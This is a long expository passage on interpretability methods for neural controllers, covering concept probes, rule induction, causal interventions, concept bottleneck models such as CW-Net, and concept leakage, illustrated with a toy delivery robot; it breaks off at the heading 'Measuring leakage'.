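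Abduction is risky for this purpose. If the robot brakes on an empty street, the smallest added fact that justifies the stop is "obstacle ahead". The program would then explain the phantom braking with an obstacle that was neither on the street nor in the readings. An engineer who uses abduction should at least mark the added facts as guesses.

### Learning the rules from the network

All of this relies on an ontology that people wrote without looking at the network. In *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) kept the mapping networks but used a program to infer the rules from the main network's classifications.

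Fulde (2023) sets out the procedure formally in a review with the same title, *Looking Inside the Black-Box*. The mapping networks supply facts about many images, and these facts together form the background knowledge BK. The main network's answers divide the images into positive and negative examples of, say, type A. An induction program then searches for a set of rules H such that BK ∪ H entails "type A" for every positive example and for no negative one. Ferreira and colleagues used only mapping networks with an accuracy of at least 90%. They ran DL-Learner, with an algorithm that favours short rules, on 3,000 drawings and tested the result on 1,000 others.

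With the 11 concepts from the earlier trains experiments, the most common rules over 20 repetitions were:

- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
- TypeB ≡ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain)
- TypeC ≡ MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain

The rules for types A and C match the human ontology. The rule for type B adds that a passenger train must not be empty. Passenger cars in these drawings always have a circle inside and empty wagons have nothing, so no correctly labelled train would be both. The extra condition may correct for cases where the mapping networks detect both. If so, part of the rule describes the mapping networks' readings rather than the classifier.

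Ferreira and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of test drawings on which the induced rules, applied to the readings, give the same answer as the main network. Leite and colleagues list the scores for different sets of concepts:

| Concepts available | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 11 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Kinds of train only | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Facts about wagons only | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |

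When the team gave the program five randomly chosen concepts, fidelity fell to an average of 72.6% over 20 such sets. With one set, the program's rule was that every train is type A, which agreed with the classifier about half the time. Low fidelity is a useful warning that important concepts are missing or poorly read. Fulde reports a correlation of 0.82 between fidelity and the mapping networks' average accuracy when the team varied the networks' training data from 50 to 1,200 drawings.

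A rule can have high fidelity without being the one the network follows, as one of the team's experiments shows. They added four traffic signals to the drawings, two at the top and two at the bottom, and trained 50 networks to detect whether any signal was on. Whenever a top signal was on, a bottom one was on too, and vice versa, so a network could succeed by using either pair. When the induction program used the dataset's labels, it always produced the rule with the bottom signals. When it used readings from each network's activations, the rule included only the top signals for 22% of the networks, only the bottom ones for 42%, and some other combination for 36%.

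The readings therefore provided information about individual networks that the labels could not. Methods that don't use activations could not distinguish two networks that always gave the same answers. One such method is *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, which mimics a classifier with queries over descriptions of the data.

The experiment still infers that a network uses a signal because the signal can be read from it. A network that ignores the top signals is unlikely to keep them in a readable form, so its mapping networks for those signals will presumably be poor, and the program will build its rule from the others. But another network might keep all four signals readable and use only two. A more direct check would be to cover the top signals in the drawings and see which networks change their answers.

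Fulde's main complaint is that the evidence comes entirely from synthetic drawings, whose almost discrete features make unrealistically high accuracy possible. He also doubts that people could label enough concepts for large modern networks or choose the right activations to read. He notes that more powerful mapping networks might make up for a poor choice of activations but could introduce false assumptions about what the main network computes.

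Other researchers apply induction to single neurons. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) ran 1,370 photographs through an image classifier and labeled the neurons of one layer with induced expressions. It labeled neuron 0 "building" and neuron 49 "footboard and chain". *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) points out that such labels identify the objects a neuron responds to but not the visual properties that drive the response.

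Background knowledge can also make learned rules broader than the evidence for them. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) gives a small example. If a network's behaviour yields the rules p₁ ∧ q → r and p₂ ∧ q → r, and p₁ and p₂ are both kinds of p, as oak and maple are kinds of tree, we can combine them into p ∧ q → r. The combined rule is easier to read, but it also covers other trees, such as birches, which the original rules did not. Similarly, if a robot brakes for pedestrians and cyclists, the rule "brakes for obstacles" would also cover fallen branches, which may never have been tested.

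### Why a valid justification may not be the real reason

Two controllers might both brake when a child steps out from behind a van, one because of the child and the other because of the van's shadow. If "pedestrian ahead" and "moving forward" are readable in both, the reasoning program produces the same justification for both stops, because it has only the rules, the readings and the output, and these are identical. The justification shows how the output could follow from the concepts, but a faithful explanation has to identify what actually produced it.

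De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite concede that their justifications are "not necessarily a representation of how neural networks really reach their outputs", but defend them with two comparisons to human explanation.

Someone can understand a geometric phenomenon before learning any coordinate system, and later explain it in Cartesian or polar coordinates. Neither explanation would literally match the person's original understanding, but both would be meaningful and plausible, and the authors think that is often enough. This is a good defence of choosing a convenient vocabulary. But Cartesian and polar descriptions of a circle can be translated into each other and always give the same points, whereas "it braked for the child" and "it braked for the shadow" lead to different predictions about what the robot will do on a cloudy day.

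The other comparison is with people who make a choice and rationalise it only when someone asks. This is probably accurate but not very reassuring, because people's reasons after the fact can be wrong, and we check them against other evidence when much depends on the answer. Unlike the robot, a driver who says "I stopped for the child" also accepts a standard that we can hold her to the next time a child steps out. The robot's ontology is a separate program with no influence on the controller, so its rules don't commit the robot to any future behaviour.

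In another respect a justification is better than a rationalisation, because its facts come from the network's own activity. How much that helps depends on where in the network the mapping networks read those facts. The mapping network for "war train" needed only four units, and the search for them began at the output. Activity so close to the output may already reflect the decision. If a mapping network detects "pedestrian ahead" partly from activity that encodes braking, the justification derives the decision to brake from one of that decision's own effects.

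This is a known problem with the deductive-nomological account of explanation, which treats an explanation as a deduction from general laws and particular facts. Holmberg and colleagues use the account to classify methods for explaining networks. In a standard counterexample, we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The deduction leaves out the direction of cause and effect, which is presumably why Holmberg and colleagues also draw on theories of causality.

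A logical explanation can be faithful to a network if it is derived from the network itself. In *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-Based Explainability*, Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha study ways to translate a network into logical constraints, which a program can use to produce explanations that are guaranteed to be correct. They acknowledge that such methods have trouble scaling. For a camera-driven controller, the constraints would also be about pixels and activations, so even a correct explanation would be hard for people to understand, which is the problem concepts were meant to solve.

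Whether the objection matters depends on the question being asked. Holmberg and colleagues found it unclear whether the literature aims to understand the model or to give people explanations they can act on. If a court asks whether the stop was warranted, a justification with true facts and accepted rules is a good answer, regardless of what happened inside the controller. But an operator who asks whether the robot will stop for the next child needs to know what actually caused the stop.

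### What an action needs beyond a label

Whether a train is of type B is a yes-or-no question, but an agent chooses among several actions as part of a longer course of behaviour. So even if mapping networks work as well on an agent's controller as Rodrigues and colleagues hope, a derivation of "must brake" would leave out much of what people ask about an action.

People often want to know why the agent did one thing and not another. Suppose a reward-trained controller estimates a future reward of −2 for braking, −2.1 for steering round the child and −60 for carrying on. The toy ontology makes braking look compulsory, although the controller rated steering nearly as good and a slightly wetter pavement might have reversed the choice. A more accurate rule would be that an obstacle ahead requires the robot to brake or steer. To derive braking from that rule, the program also needs a reason against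 steering, such as a cyclist alongside. The engineer therefore needs mapping networks for concepts that bear on the rejected actions as well as the chosen one.

Goals are harder. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proposes a definition of intention for agents trained by reward, based on the outcomes they implicitly expect, and claims a proof that no method applied after training could recover such intentions. A simple case shows the difficulty. If rewards depend only on where the robot ends up, the estimated value of an action is

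Q(s, a) = Σ N(s′) R(s′)

where N(s′) is the expected number of later visits to situation s′ and R(s′) is the reward there. A value of 10 for turning left could mean a certain delivery worth 10 or an even chance of one worth 20. The estimate is the same in both cases, so nobody can work back from it to the outcome the robot was heading for.

The 2020 paper's remedy is to learn a map of expected outcomes as well. According to the paper, this works best in small environments that are easy to visualise, but the map could be learned over human concepts instead of raw situations. That would suit the delivery robot, whose expected outcome could then be "crossing reached, no pedestrian ahead". But such a map, unlike a mapping network, could not be added to a finished controller. Some controllers may compute predictions that a mapping network can read, as AlphaZero's network apparently does for a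 checkmate one move away, but an engineer can't assume that a given controller does.

Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues take another approach with an agent that plays the video game StarCraft II. A cognitive model, a program built to imitate human reasoning, uses the network's activity to predict the agent's behaviour. The uncertainty of those predictions could be a signal for or against attributing a particular representation to the network. This ties an explanation to what the agent does next, unlike a justification for a single output.

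The reason for an action may also lie in the past. The robot may be moving slowly along an empty pavement because a child disappeared behind a van three seconds ago, or because it took a wrong turn into a narrow street a minute earlier. The current image would not show either event. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (2022) describes an agent that stores its decisions in a memory, which a program can later query to explain how the agent carried out a task. The explanations also helped with training, because they simplified exploration for untrained agents.

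*Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2023) calls for a similar shift, from interpreting single decisions to giving a coherent account of an agent's behaviour, fitted to the person who asks. Such an account has to be selective, because a ten-minute delivery at five images a second involves 3,000 outputs, each with its own justifications. An operator who asks why the meal arrived late needs perhaps two or three of those justifications.

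## Testing whether the agent acts on the concept

Suppose the delivery robot's controller has two units that respond to obstacles. Each has activation 1 when something blocks the way and 0 otherwise, and the braking command is

brake = 0 × u₁ + 0.9 × u₂

A mapping network that reads u₁ is right on every image, including images from streets it was never trained on. But if an engineer sets u₁ to 0 while a child stands in front of the robot, the command stays at 0.9. If she sets u₂ to 0 instead, the command drops to 0 and the robot drives on.

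The first unit might help with steering, or it might be left over from an early stage of training. No held-out test can show which unit controls the brake, because the two units match on every image. Covering the child with a grey square would not help, since both units would fall to 0. The engineer has to change one unit without changing the other, which she can do only inside the controller.

### Erasing, adding and swapping

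An intervention changes a controller's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. The controller runs as usual up to some layer, where the engineer replaces the activations h with altered ones h′. The remaining layers then compute the action from h′. The image and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the action comes from the edit.

To erase a concept, the engineer removes whatever a linear probe uses to read it. If w is the list of the probe's weights, the edit is

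h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w · h is 3 and w · w is 2, so h′ = (0.5, −0.5). The edit makes the probe's weighted sum 0 for every image, so the probe's output no longer distinguishes one image from another. If the robot still brakes for children, its decision did not require the information the probe used.

The engineer can also add the concept's direction w to h, giving h′ = h + αw, where α sets the size of the change. On an empty street, this raises the probe's score for "pedestrian ahead", and she can see whether the robot brakes. This tests whether the concept can cause a decision, whereas erasing the concept tests whether the decision requires it.

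In swapping, the engineer runs the controller on a scene with a child, records some of the activations, and copies them into a run on a scene without a child. In simulation, the two scenes can be identical apart from the child. Copying u₂ into the run without the child makes the robot brake, while copying u₁ has no effect.

### What erasure showed in a language network

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether the language network BERT relies on grammar to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, erased the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

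They added two controls. In the first, they erased the same number of random directions to show how much damage any erasure of that size would do. In the second, they gave the correct labels back to the network after the erasure and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

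| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy | Words correct after erasure | After random erasure | After giving labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

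BERT clearly used information about parts of speech. But as with u₁ in the robot, erasing information about where phrases start did no harm, even though probes could read it with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used this information. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-start result is enough to show that a network can carry readable information that its later layers don't use.

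The row for grammatical relations shows how erasure can destroy other information. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much harm. Giving the labels back repaired only part of the damage. In the robot, erasing "pedestrian ahead" might also remove "upright shape", and that second loss might make the robot hit a lamp post.

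The outcome also depended on how hard the task was. The table's figures are for words that BERT could see in its input. When the researchers hid the word and BERT had to predict it from context, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. An engineer who tested her robot only in clear daylight, when many cues point to the same action, could similarly miss a concept that the controller needs at dusk.

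### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues intervened on an agent trained by reward to play Sokoban. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in component for predicting the results of its moves and no search procedure like AlphaZero's. Each of its network's three layers held 32 numbers for every square and updated them three times per move.

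The researchers probed for two concepts: the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from the agent's later behaviour, so the researchers can assign them only after the game ends. If a probe can predict them early in a game, the network holds something like a plan.

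The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers at the square in question and had 160 weights. They did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the smallest probes but helped the raw-board probes considerably, so the agent seems to store each prediction at the square it concerns.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, they tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive updates, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first route took a box into a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way, and after a few more updates a longer, workable route replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the arrows went around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes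 did not change.

The agent's plans improved when it had extra time. When the researchers made it stand still for its first five moves, the arrows matched its later behaviour better as the updates went on. They also built levels in which the agent's natural first push would seal off a corridor with a box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but had to wait three moves to do so when it was 14 squares long.

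The probe results could still reflect u₁, a plan that the probes can read but the agent ignores. To test this, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route to the area with the boxes. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent had stepped there. In another 200 levels, they did the same with the route of a box. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

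| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between sets. Disturbing the short route with arbitrary numbers is apparently sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The evidence is therefore how much more often the probe vectors succeeded than the random ones, a margin that ranges from about 25 to 76 percentage points. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also changed after the edit, which suggests that the edit altered the agent's plan rather than just disrupting its movements.

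This is good evidence that this agent acts on these concepts. But the researchers designed the levels to give the agent two similar routes, and Sokoban is unusually convenient for interventions because each square of the board has its own place in the network. A camera-driven controller has no such layout. An engineer would also have to repeat the edit for every image, as the researchers did at every step for the short route, because at five images a second new views of the street would soon overwrite a single edit.

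### Injecting a concept into a classifier

*On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2023) proposes a direct counterpart to mapping networks for interventions. The method changes a network's activations so that the network responds as if a concept were present, without altering the picture. Input Reduce may keep only one of two units that carry the same information, but an intervention has to find and change both, because an unchanged unit would still carry the old value.

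The method first measures how well each unit separates examples with the concept from examples without it. The best measure the researchers tried is 1 minus the overlap between the unit's activations in the two groups, so a unit with no overlap scores 1. They call the units that score above a cut-off "concept neurons". To inject the concept, they set each of these units to its median activation over the examples with the concept, and to remove it, they use the median over the examples without it.

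*On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, a 2025 version of the study by de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, applied the method to the type A train classifier, using 200 drawings with each concept and 200 without. The method selected between 11 and 21 of the classifier's about two million units for each of four relevant concepts. For irrelevant concepts such as "has an open-roof car", it found no units that separated the drawings well.

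The ontology determines what each edit should do. If a train has a passenger car but no reinforced car, injecting "has a reinforced car" should change the answer to type A, because trains with both are war trains, which are type A. If the train has neither car, the same injection should not change the answer. For this concept, the classifier changed its answer in 99.8% of the drawings where the ontology required a change and kept it in 99.0% of those where it did not. Across all four concepts, for both injection and removal, the lowest figure was 91.0%.

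This goes well beyond a justification, which uses the ontology's rules without checking that the classifier follows them, because here the classifier's answers changed as the rules predict. The result is also evidence that the chosen units don't just encode "type A". If they did, injecting them would also have changed the answer for trains without passenger cars.

Mapping networks can also show how injecting one concept affects others. When de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite injected "empty train" into 1,000 drawings of trains with passenger cars, the reading for "has a passenger car" switched to absent in 95.6% of them. When they injected "has a passenger car" into 1,000 drawings of empty trains, the reading for "empty train" switched to absent in only 2%. They conclude that the classifier learned that empty trains have no passenger cars but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. These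 two rules are logically equivalent, so the classifier did not learn the rule in the form the ontology gives it. However, the 95.6% may partly reflect the edit itself, because the mapping network may take some of the edited units as inputs.

The method can help locate the cause of a mistake. The researchers took type A trains that the classifier had missed and in which a mapping network had failed to detect the train's reinforced car. Injecting the concept corrected 96.1% of these errors. The robot's engineer could do the same after a collision. If the reading was "no pedestrian" and injecting "pedestrian ahead" makes the controller brake, the fault lay in detecting the child. If the controller still doesn't brake, the fault lies later in the controller's processing.

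The results on photographs are less conclusive. With a classifier of real road signs, at least 91.4% of answers were as expected in every test. With a large image classifier, the researchers covered the faces of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a dog breed, and accuracy on that breed fell from 70% to 36%. Injecting "Rhodesian ridgeback face" into 109 units brought it back to 64%. But they had defined the concept with pictures of ridgebacks, so some of those units may encode the breed rather than the face. If so, the injection partly supplied the answer. Injecting the same values while the classifier processes pictures of other breeds would help settle this.

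### Edits that would never occur on the street

In ordinary driving, the robot's units u₁ and u₂ are always both 0 or both 1. An engineer who changes only one of them creates a combination that the controller has never produced by itself, and the later layers may respond to it in ways that have nothing to do with normal driving. Suppose the next layer has a third unit, d, which also feeds the brake:

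d = max(0, u₁ − u₂)
brake = 0.9 × u₂ + 0.9 × d

On every real street u₁ equals u₂, so d is 0 and u₂ alone controls the braking. The engineer sets u₁ to 1 on an empty street. This makes d equal 1 and the robot brakes, so she concludes that u₁ controls the brake. She then sets u₂ to 0 in front of a child. This also makes d equal 1 and the command stays at 0.9, so she concludes that u₂ does not matter. Both conclusions are wrong about how the robot normally brakes, although she carried out the experiments correctly.

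*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this sort of departure is common across a wide variety of intervention methods, which often produced activations outside the network's natural range. The paper separates harmless departures from pernicious ones by how the rest of the network responds. If later layers treat the edited activations as they would natural ones, the departure does not affect the conclusion. The unit d makes the departure pernicious.

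Copying activations from a real scene ensures that the controller can produce each value, but the combination of values may still be new. Copying an entire layer avoids new combinations within that layer, but it also brings over everything else in the scene, including the van and its shadow. The more precisely an edit isolates a concept, the more likely it is to create an unnatural state. The engineer can measure how far the edited activations lie from any she has recorded, and distrust the results when the distance is large. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* also tests a modified training objective for finding edits, which improved interventions on unfamiliar inputs, though only on synthetic tasks.

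### Causes hidden by a backup

A controller may also have more than one route to the same action. Suppose u₂ responds to the shape of an obstacle, another unit u₃ responds to anything that grows quickly in the image, and either is enough:

brake = 0.9 × max(u₂, u₃)

When a child steps out, both u₂ and u₃ are active. Erasing either one changes nothing because the other keeps the command at 0.9. Each unit looks irrelevant when tested alone, although together they cause all of the braking.

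Erasing both would reveal this, but the engineer doesn't know in advance which units back each other up, and 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs. Elazar and colleagues' repeated erasure removes every copy of a concept that a linear probe can find in one layer, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's method changes all the units that separate the examples well. Both miss copies encoded in other ways. It is hard to rule out every other route in a finished controller, but one could instead build a controller whose decisions must pass through a layer of named concepts.

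Adding a concept can expose causes that erasure misses. On an empty street, setting either unit to 1 makes this robot brake. But adding can miss causes that work only in combination with something else. Injecting "obstacle ahead" into a robot that is standing still should do nothing, since there is no movement to stop. A single intervention with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the concept, and the engineer should try the opposite kind of edit in several situations before drawing that conclusion.

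### When a flexible edit can fit any explanation

Interventions can also succeed too easily. Researchers often want to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. For example, a network might receive two pairs of items and have to determine whether the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether the items in each pair are equal, then compares the two results.

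To test this, researchers look for an alignment map, φ, that converts the activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the step "first pair equal". They take activations h from one input and k from another, apply φ to both, replace the numbers for that step in φ(h) with those from φ(k), and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. If the first pair is equal in one input and unequal in the other, this replacement should reverse the network's answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

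Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if φ can be any invertible function, because any algorithm that solves a task then gets a perfect score on any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for any given output, some setting of each layer's activations will produce it.

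The reason is that every input leaves distinct activations, so φ can act as a table that lists what the algorithm would compute at each step for each input. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to whichever activations lead the network to the required answer. The perfect score is then due to φ and is not evidence of how the network solves the task. A large mapping network that memorises labels is misleading in the same way, and control tasks are designed to detect this.

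The experiments show that this problem arises in practice as well as in theory. On the task with four items, flexible maps scored over 80% even when the network was untrained and had random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Flexible maps reached 100% on models with random weights. The maps also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task.

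Restricting φ to linear maps restores much of the test's meaning, because a linear map can mix and reweight activations but can't act as a lookup table for inputs. In the largest language model tested, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. On the task with four items, linear maps also fitted the algorithm less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, a difference that disappeared with flexible maps.

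Like a linear probe, a linear map can miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Another safeguard is to test φ on unfamiliar material. The flexible maps scored poorly when the test sentences contained only names absent from training.

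The two main intervention studies described earlier use simple edits. Bush and colleagues added fixed vectors from linear probes with 160 weights, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite set individual units to fixed values. Neither edit can store a table of inputs, so the theorem casts little doubt on their results. If such simple edits fail on the robot, an engineer may want to train a more flexible one. She should then check it as she would a large mapping network, on copies of the controller with random weights and on streets not used to train it.

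## Making the controller decide through named concepts

Interventions on a finished controller can miss a cause when a second route leads to the same action. An engineer can avoid searching for these routes by building a concept layer, a row of scores for named concepts, into the path from the camera to the command. In machine vision, researchers call this kind of network a concept bottleneck model. An encoder g turns the input x into the scores, and a predictor f turns the scores into the output, so the network computes f(g(x)).

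A concept layer is part of the controller's decision, whereas a mapping network can be removed without changing how the delivery robot drives. If the brakes receive only two scores, one for "pedestrian ahead" and one for "wet ground", the engineer can test whether the robot stops for pedestrians by lowering the first score and watching the command. People can also use the scores to give the network information while it is working. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be hard to communicate by editing pixels.

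### How the Concept-Wrapper Network chooses a path

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional applied this idea to cars with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they described in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net converts an existing planner, the network that picks the car's path, into one that decides through concepts.

The original planner compares several candidate trajectories. Its encoder turns the scene and a candidate into a list of activations z, its reward layer R turns z into a single number, and the car follows the candidate with the highest number. CW-Net keeps the encoder frozen and replaces what comes after it. A concept classifier C turns z into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer R′ works from those scores alone:

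- Original planner: follow the candidate with the highest R(z)
- CW-Net: follow the candidate with the highest R′(C(z))

Training aims to make the scores match the concept labels and the final choices match those of the original planner. According to MIT News, the team used 130 million scenes from self-driving cars, each labelled with several concepts. C is therefore much like a mapping network, except that the car acts on its output. The two aims can conflict because the original planner may respond to things that nobody labelled.

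### Good driving on poorly read concepts

In the team's preprint, CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of the original planner's. Tomov (2026), a co-author of the *Nature* study, also gives "less than 1%" for that study in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, a post on Motional's website, though he says the comparison was with top driving algorithms. For the road tests, the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. The small difference is encouraging, but an average over mostly uneventful driving can hide a large change in the few scenes where somebody steps into the road.

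The concept readings in the preprint were much weaker. Accuracy was 54%, precision 23% and recall (sensitivity) 77%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.31. When the classifier predicted that a concept was present, it was wrong about three times out of four. These figures are probably averages over several concepts, since a single concept with that precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.35. As a rough guide, a single concept with these figures would be present in about 16% of cases, and a classifier that always predicted "absent" would be right 84% of the time.

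The published version may read concepts better. Its training data differ from the preprint's, and MIT News credits the size of the new dataset with making the readings accurate in a wide range of settings. But the accounts by MIT News and Tomov give a figure only for the driving, not for the accuracy of the concepts that are supposed to explain it.

The cut-off may partly explain why the planner drives so well despite reading the concepts so badly. If C gives "close to cyclist" a score of 0.9 next to a real cyclist and 0.6 on an empty road, a cut-off of 0.5 counts the concept as "present" in both cases, but R′ can still distinguish them. Alternatively, the scores may carry useful information that has little to do with their names.

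### What "causally faithful" guarantees

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the last part of the planner acts only on the concepts. This is right in the sense that nothing in a scene can affect CW-Net's choice without changing a candidate's concept scores. Justifications that a reasoning program derives from an ontology do not have this guarantee.

However, the guarantee applies only to the wrapped planner. That is enough for a passenger in a car that CW-Net drives, but an engineer who wants to diagnose the original planner needs more. R and R′ could choose the same path for different reasons, or choose different paths and still earn similar average scores. The shared encoder helps a little, because both planners will miss a cyclist who leaves no trace in z. But if z contains the cyclist and C misses it, the original planner might brake in time while CW-Net drives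 on. The engineer should at least measure how often the two planners choose the same candidate, especially in scenes with sudden stops. The planner is also only one part of the car. In one of the team's road tests, a separate emergency system stopped the car for a cyclist.

A score can also cause the car's behaviour but have the wrong name. Suppose most stopped vehicles in the training scenes had their hazard lights on, and C learned to respond to flashing orange lights. A flashing lamp at roadworks would then raise the score for "approaching stopped vehicle", and the car would brake. Lowering the score would prevent the braking, so the score would pass the intervention test, but the explanation on the display would be false. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work by Margeloiu and colleagues, who found from saliency maps that an accurate concept score does not necessarily rely on features of that concept.

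*Escaping Local Views* (2026) trains a team of agents to fight battles in StarCraft through a layer of concept slots, without any concept labels. Each slot gets its name only after training, from the kind of observation whose reconstruction depends on it most. The slots clearly affect play. The unmodified team won all its games, but won only 20% when the researchers fixed one slot's probability at 1, and 90% when they did the same to either of two others. With ten games per setting, the difference between 90% and 100% is a single game, but the fall to 20% is hard to explain by chance. These results show that a slot can affect play, but not that its name is accurate, because shuffling the names would leave the results unchanged.

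*Prism* (2026) numbers its concepts instead of naming them. Its agent plays the board game Go and assigns each position to one concept, which then determines the move. The researchers replaced the assigned concept with each of five alternatives in 500 positions and measured how often the move changed. They also replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a particular concept was active. For concept 16, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the agent's win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. For concept 47, which was active twice as often, the win rate fell by only 9.4 percentage points. An operator who ranked these two concepts by how often they appeared on a display would have put the less important one first.

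### Why the rejected paths matter

CW-Net computes concepts for every candidate trajectory, but a display that shows only the chosen trajectory's concepts can leave out the reason for the choice. Suppose there are two concepts, and R′ subtracts 4 times the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 8 times the score for "close to cyclist". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | R′ |
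|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.60 | 0.10 | −3.2 |
| Swerve left | 0.10 | 0.80 | −6.8 |
| Carry on | 0.95 | 0.10 | −4.6 |

The car brakes, and the display shows "approaching stopped vehicle". The stopped vehicle explains why the car didn't carry on, but the car braked instead of swerving because of the cyclist. Without the cyclist, the second column of scores would be 0 and swerving would win with −0.4. The driver never sees the cyclist's score because it is high only for a path that the car didn't take.

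This is easy to fix, because CW-Net has already computed the missing scores. The display could show the best rejected candidate and the concept that counted most against it. A driver may not have time to read that much, but an engineer reviewing the stop afterwards would.

### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose the delivery robot has a concept layer with two scores, p for "pedestrian ahead" and w for "wet ground". When p is high, the robot brakes if 10w − 1.5 is positive and steers round the pedestrian if it is negative. This makes sense because steering is riskier on wet ground. On dry ground, the robot should still brake if a cyclist is alongside, but the layer has no concept for cyclists.

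Training can produce an encoder that gets around this. On dry ground, the encoder might learn to output w = 0.1 when the robot is alone and w = 0.2 when a cyclist is alongside. The sum is then −0.5 when the robot is alone, so it steers, and 0.5 when the cyclist is there, so it brakes. The operator sees "pedestrian ahead: yes, wet ground: no" both times. The training penalty is small, because moving w from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the loss for the wet-ground label only from about 0.11 to 0.22.

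Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the network's score for it, and Y the correct output. Then the score leaks information about

- the task, if I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- another concept, if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Consider only the robot's scenes on dry ground with a pedestrian ahead, and suppose a cyclist is alongside in half of them. The wet-ground score holds one full bit of information about whether to brake, even though the true label is always "no" and so holds none.

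Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. An operator who notices that the ground is dry might set w to 0. This would erase the only trace of the cyclist, and the robot would steer into the cyclist's path. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace such problems to the training target, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. They point out that a score could even encode the entire input and still satisfy this requirement.

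### Measuring leakage

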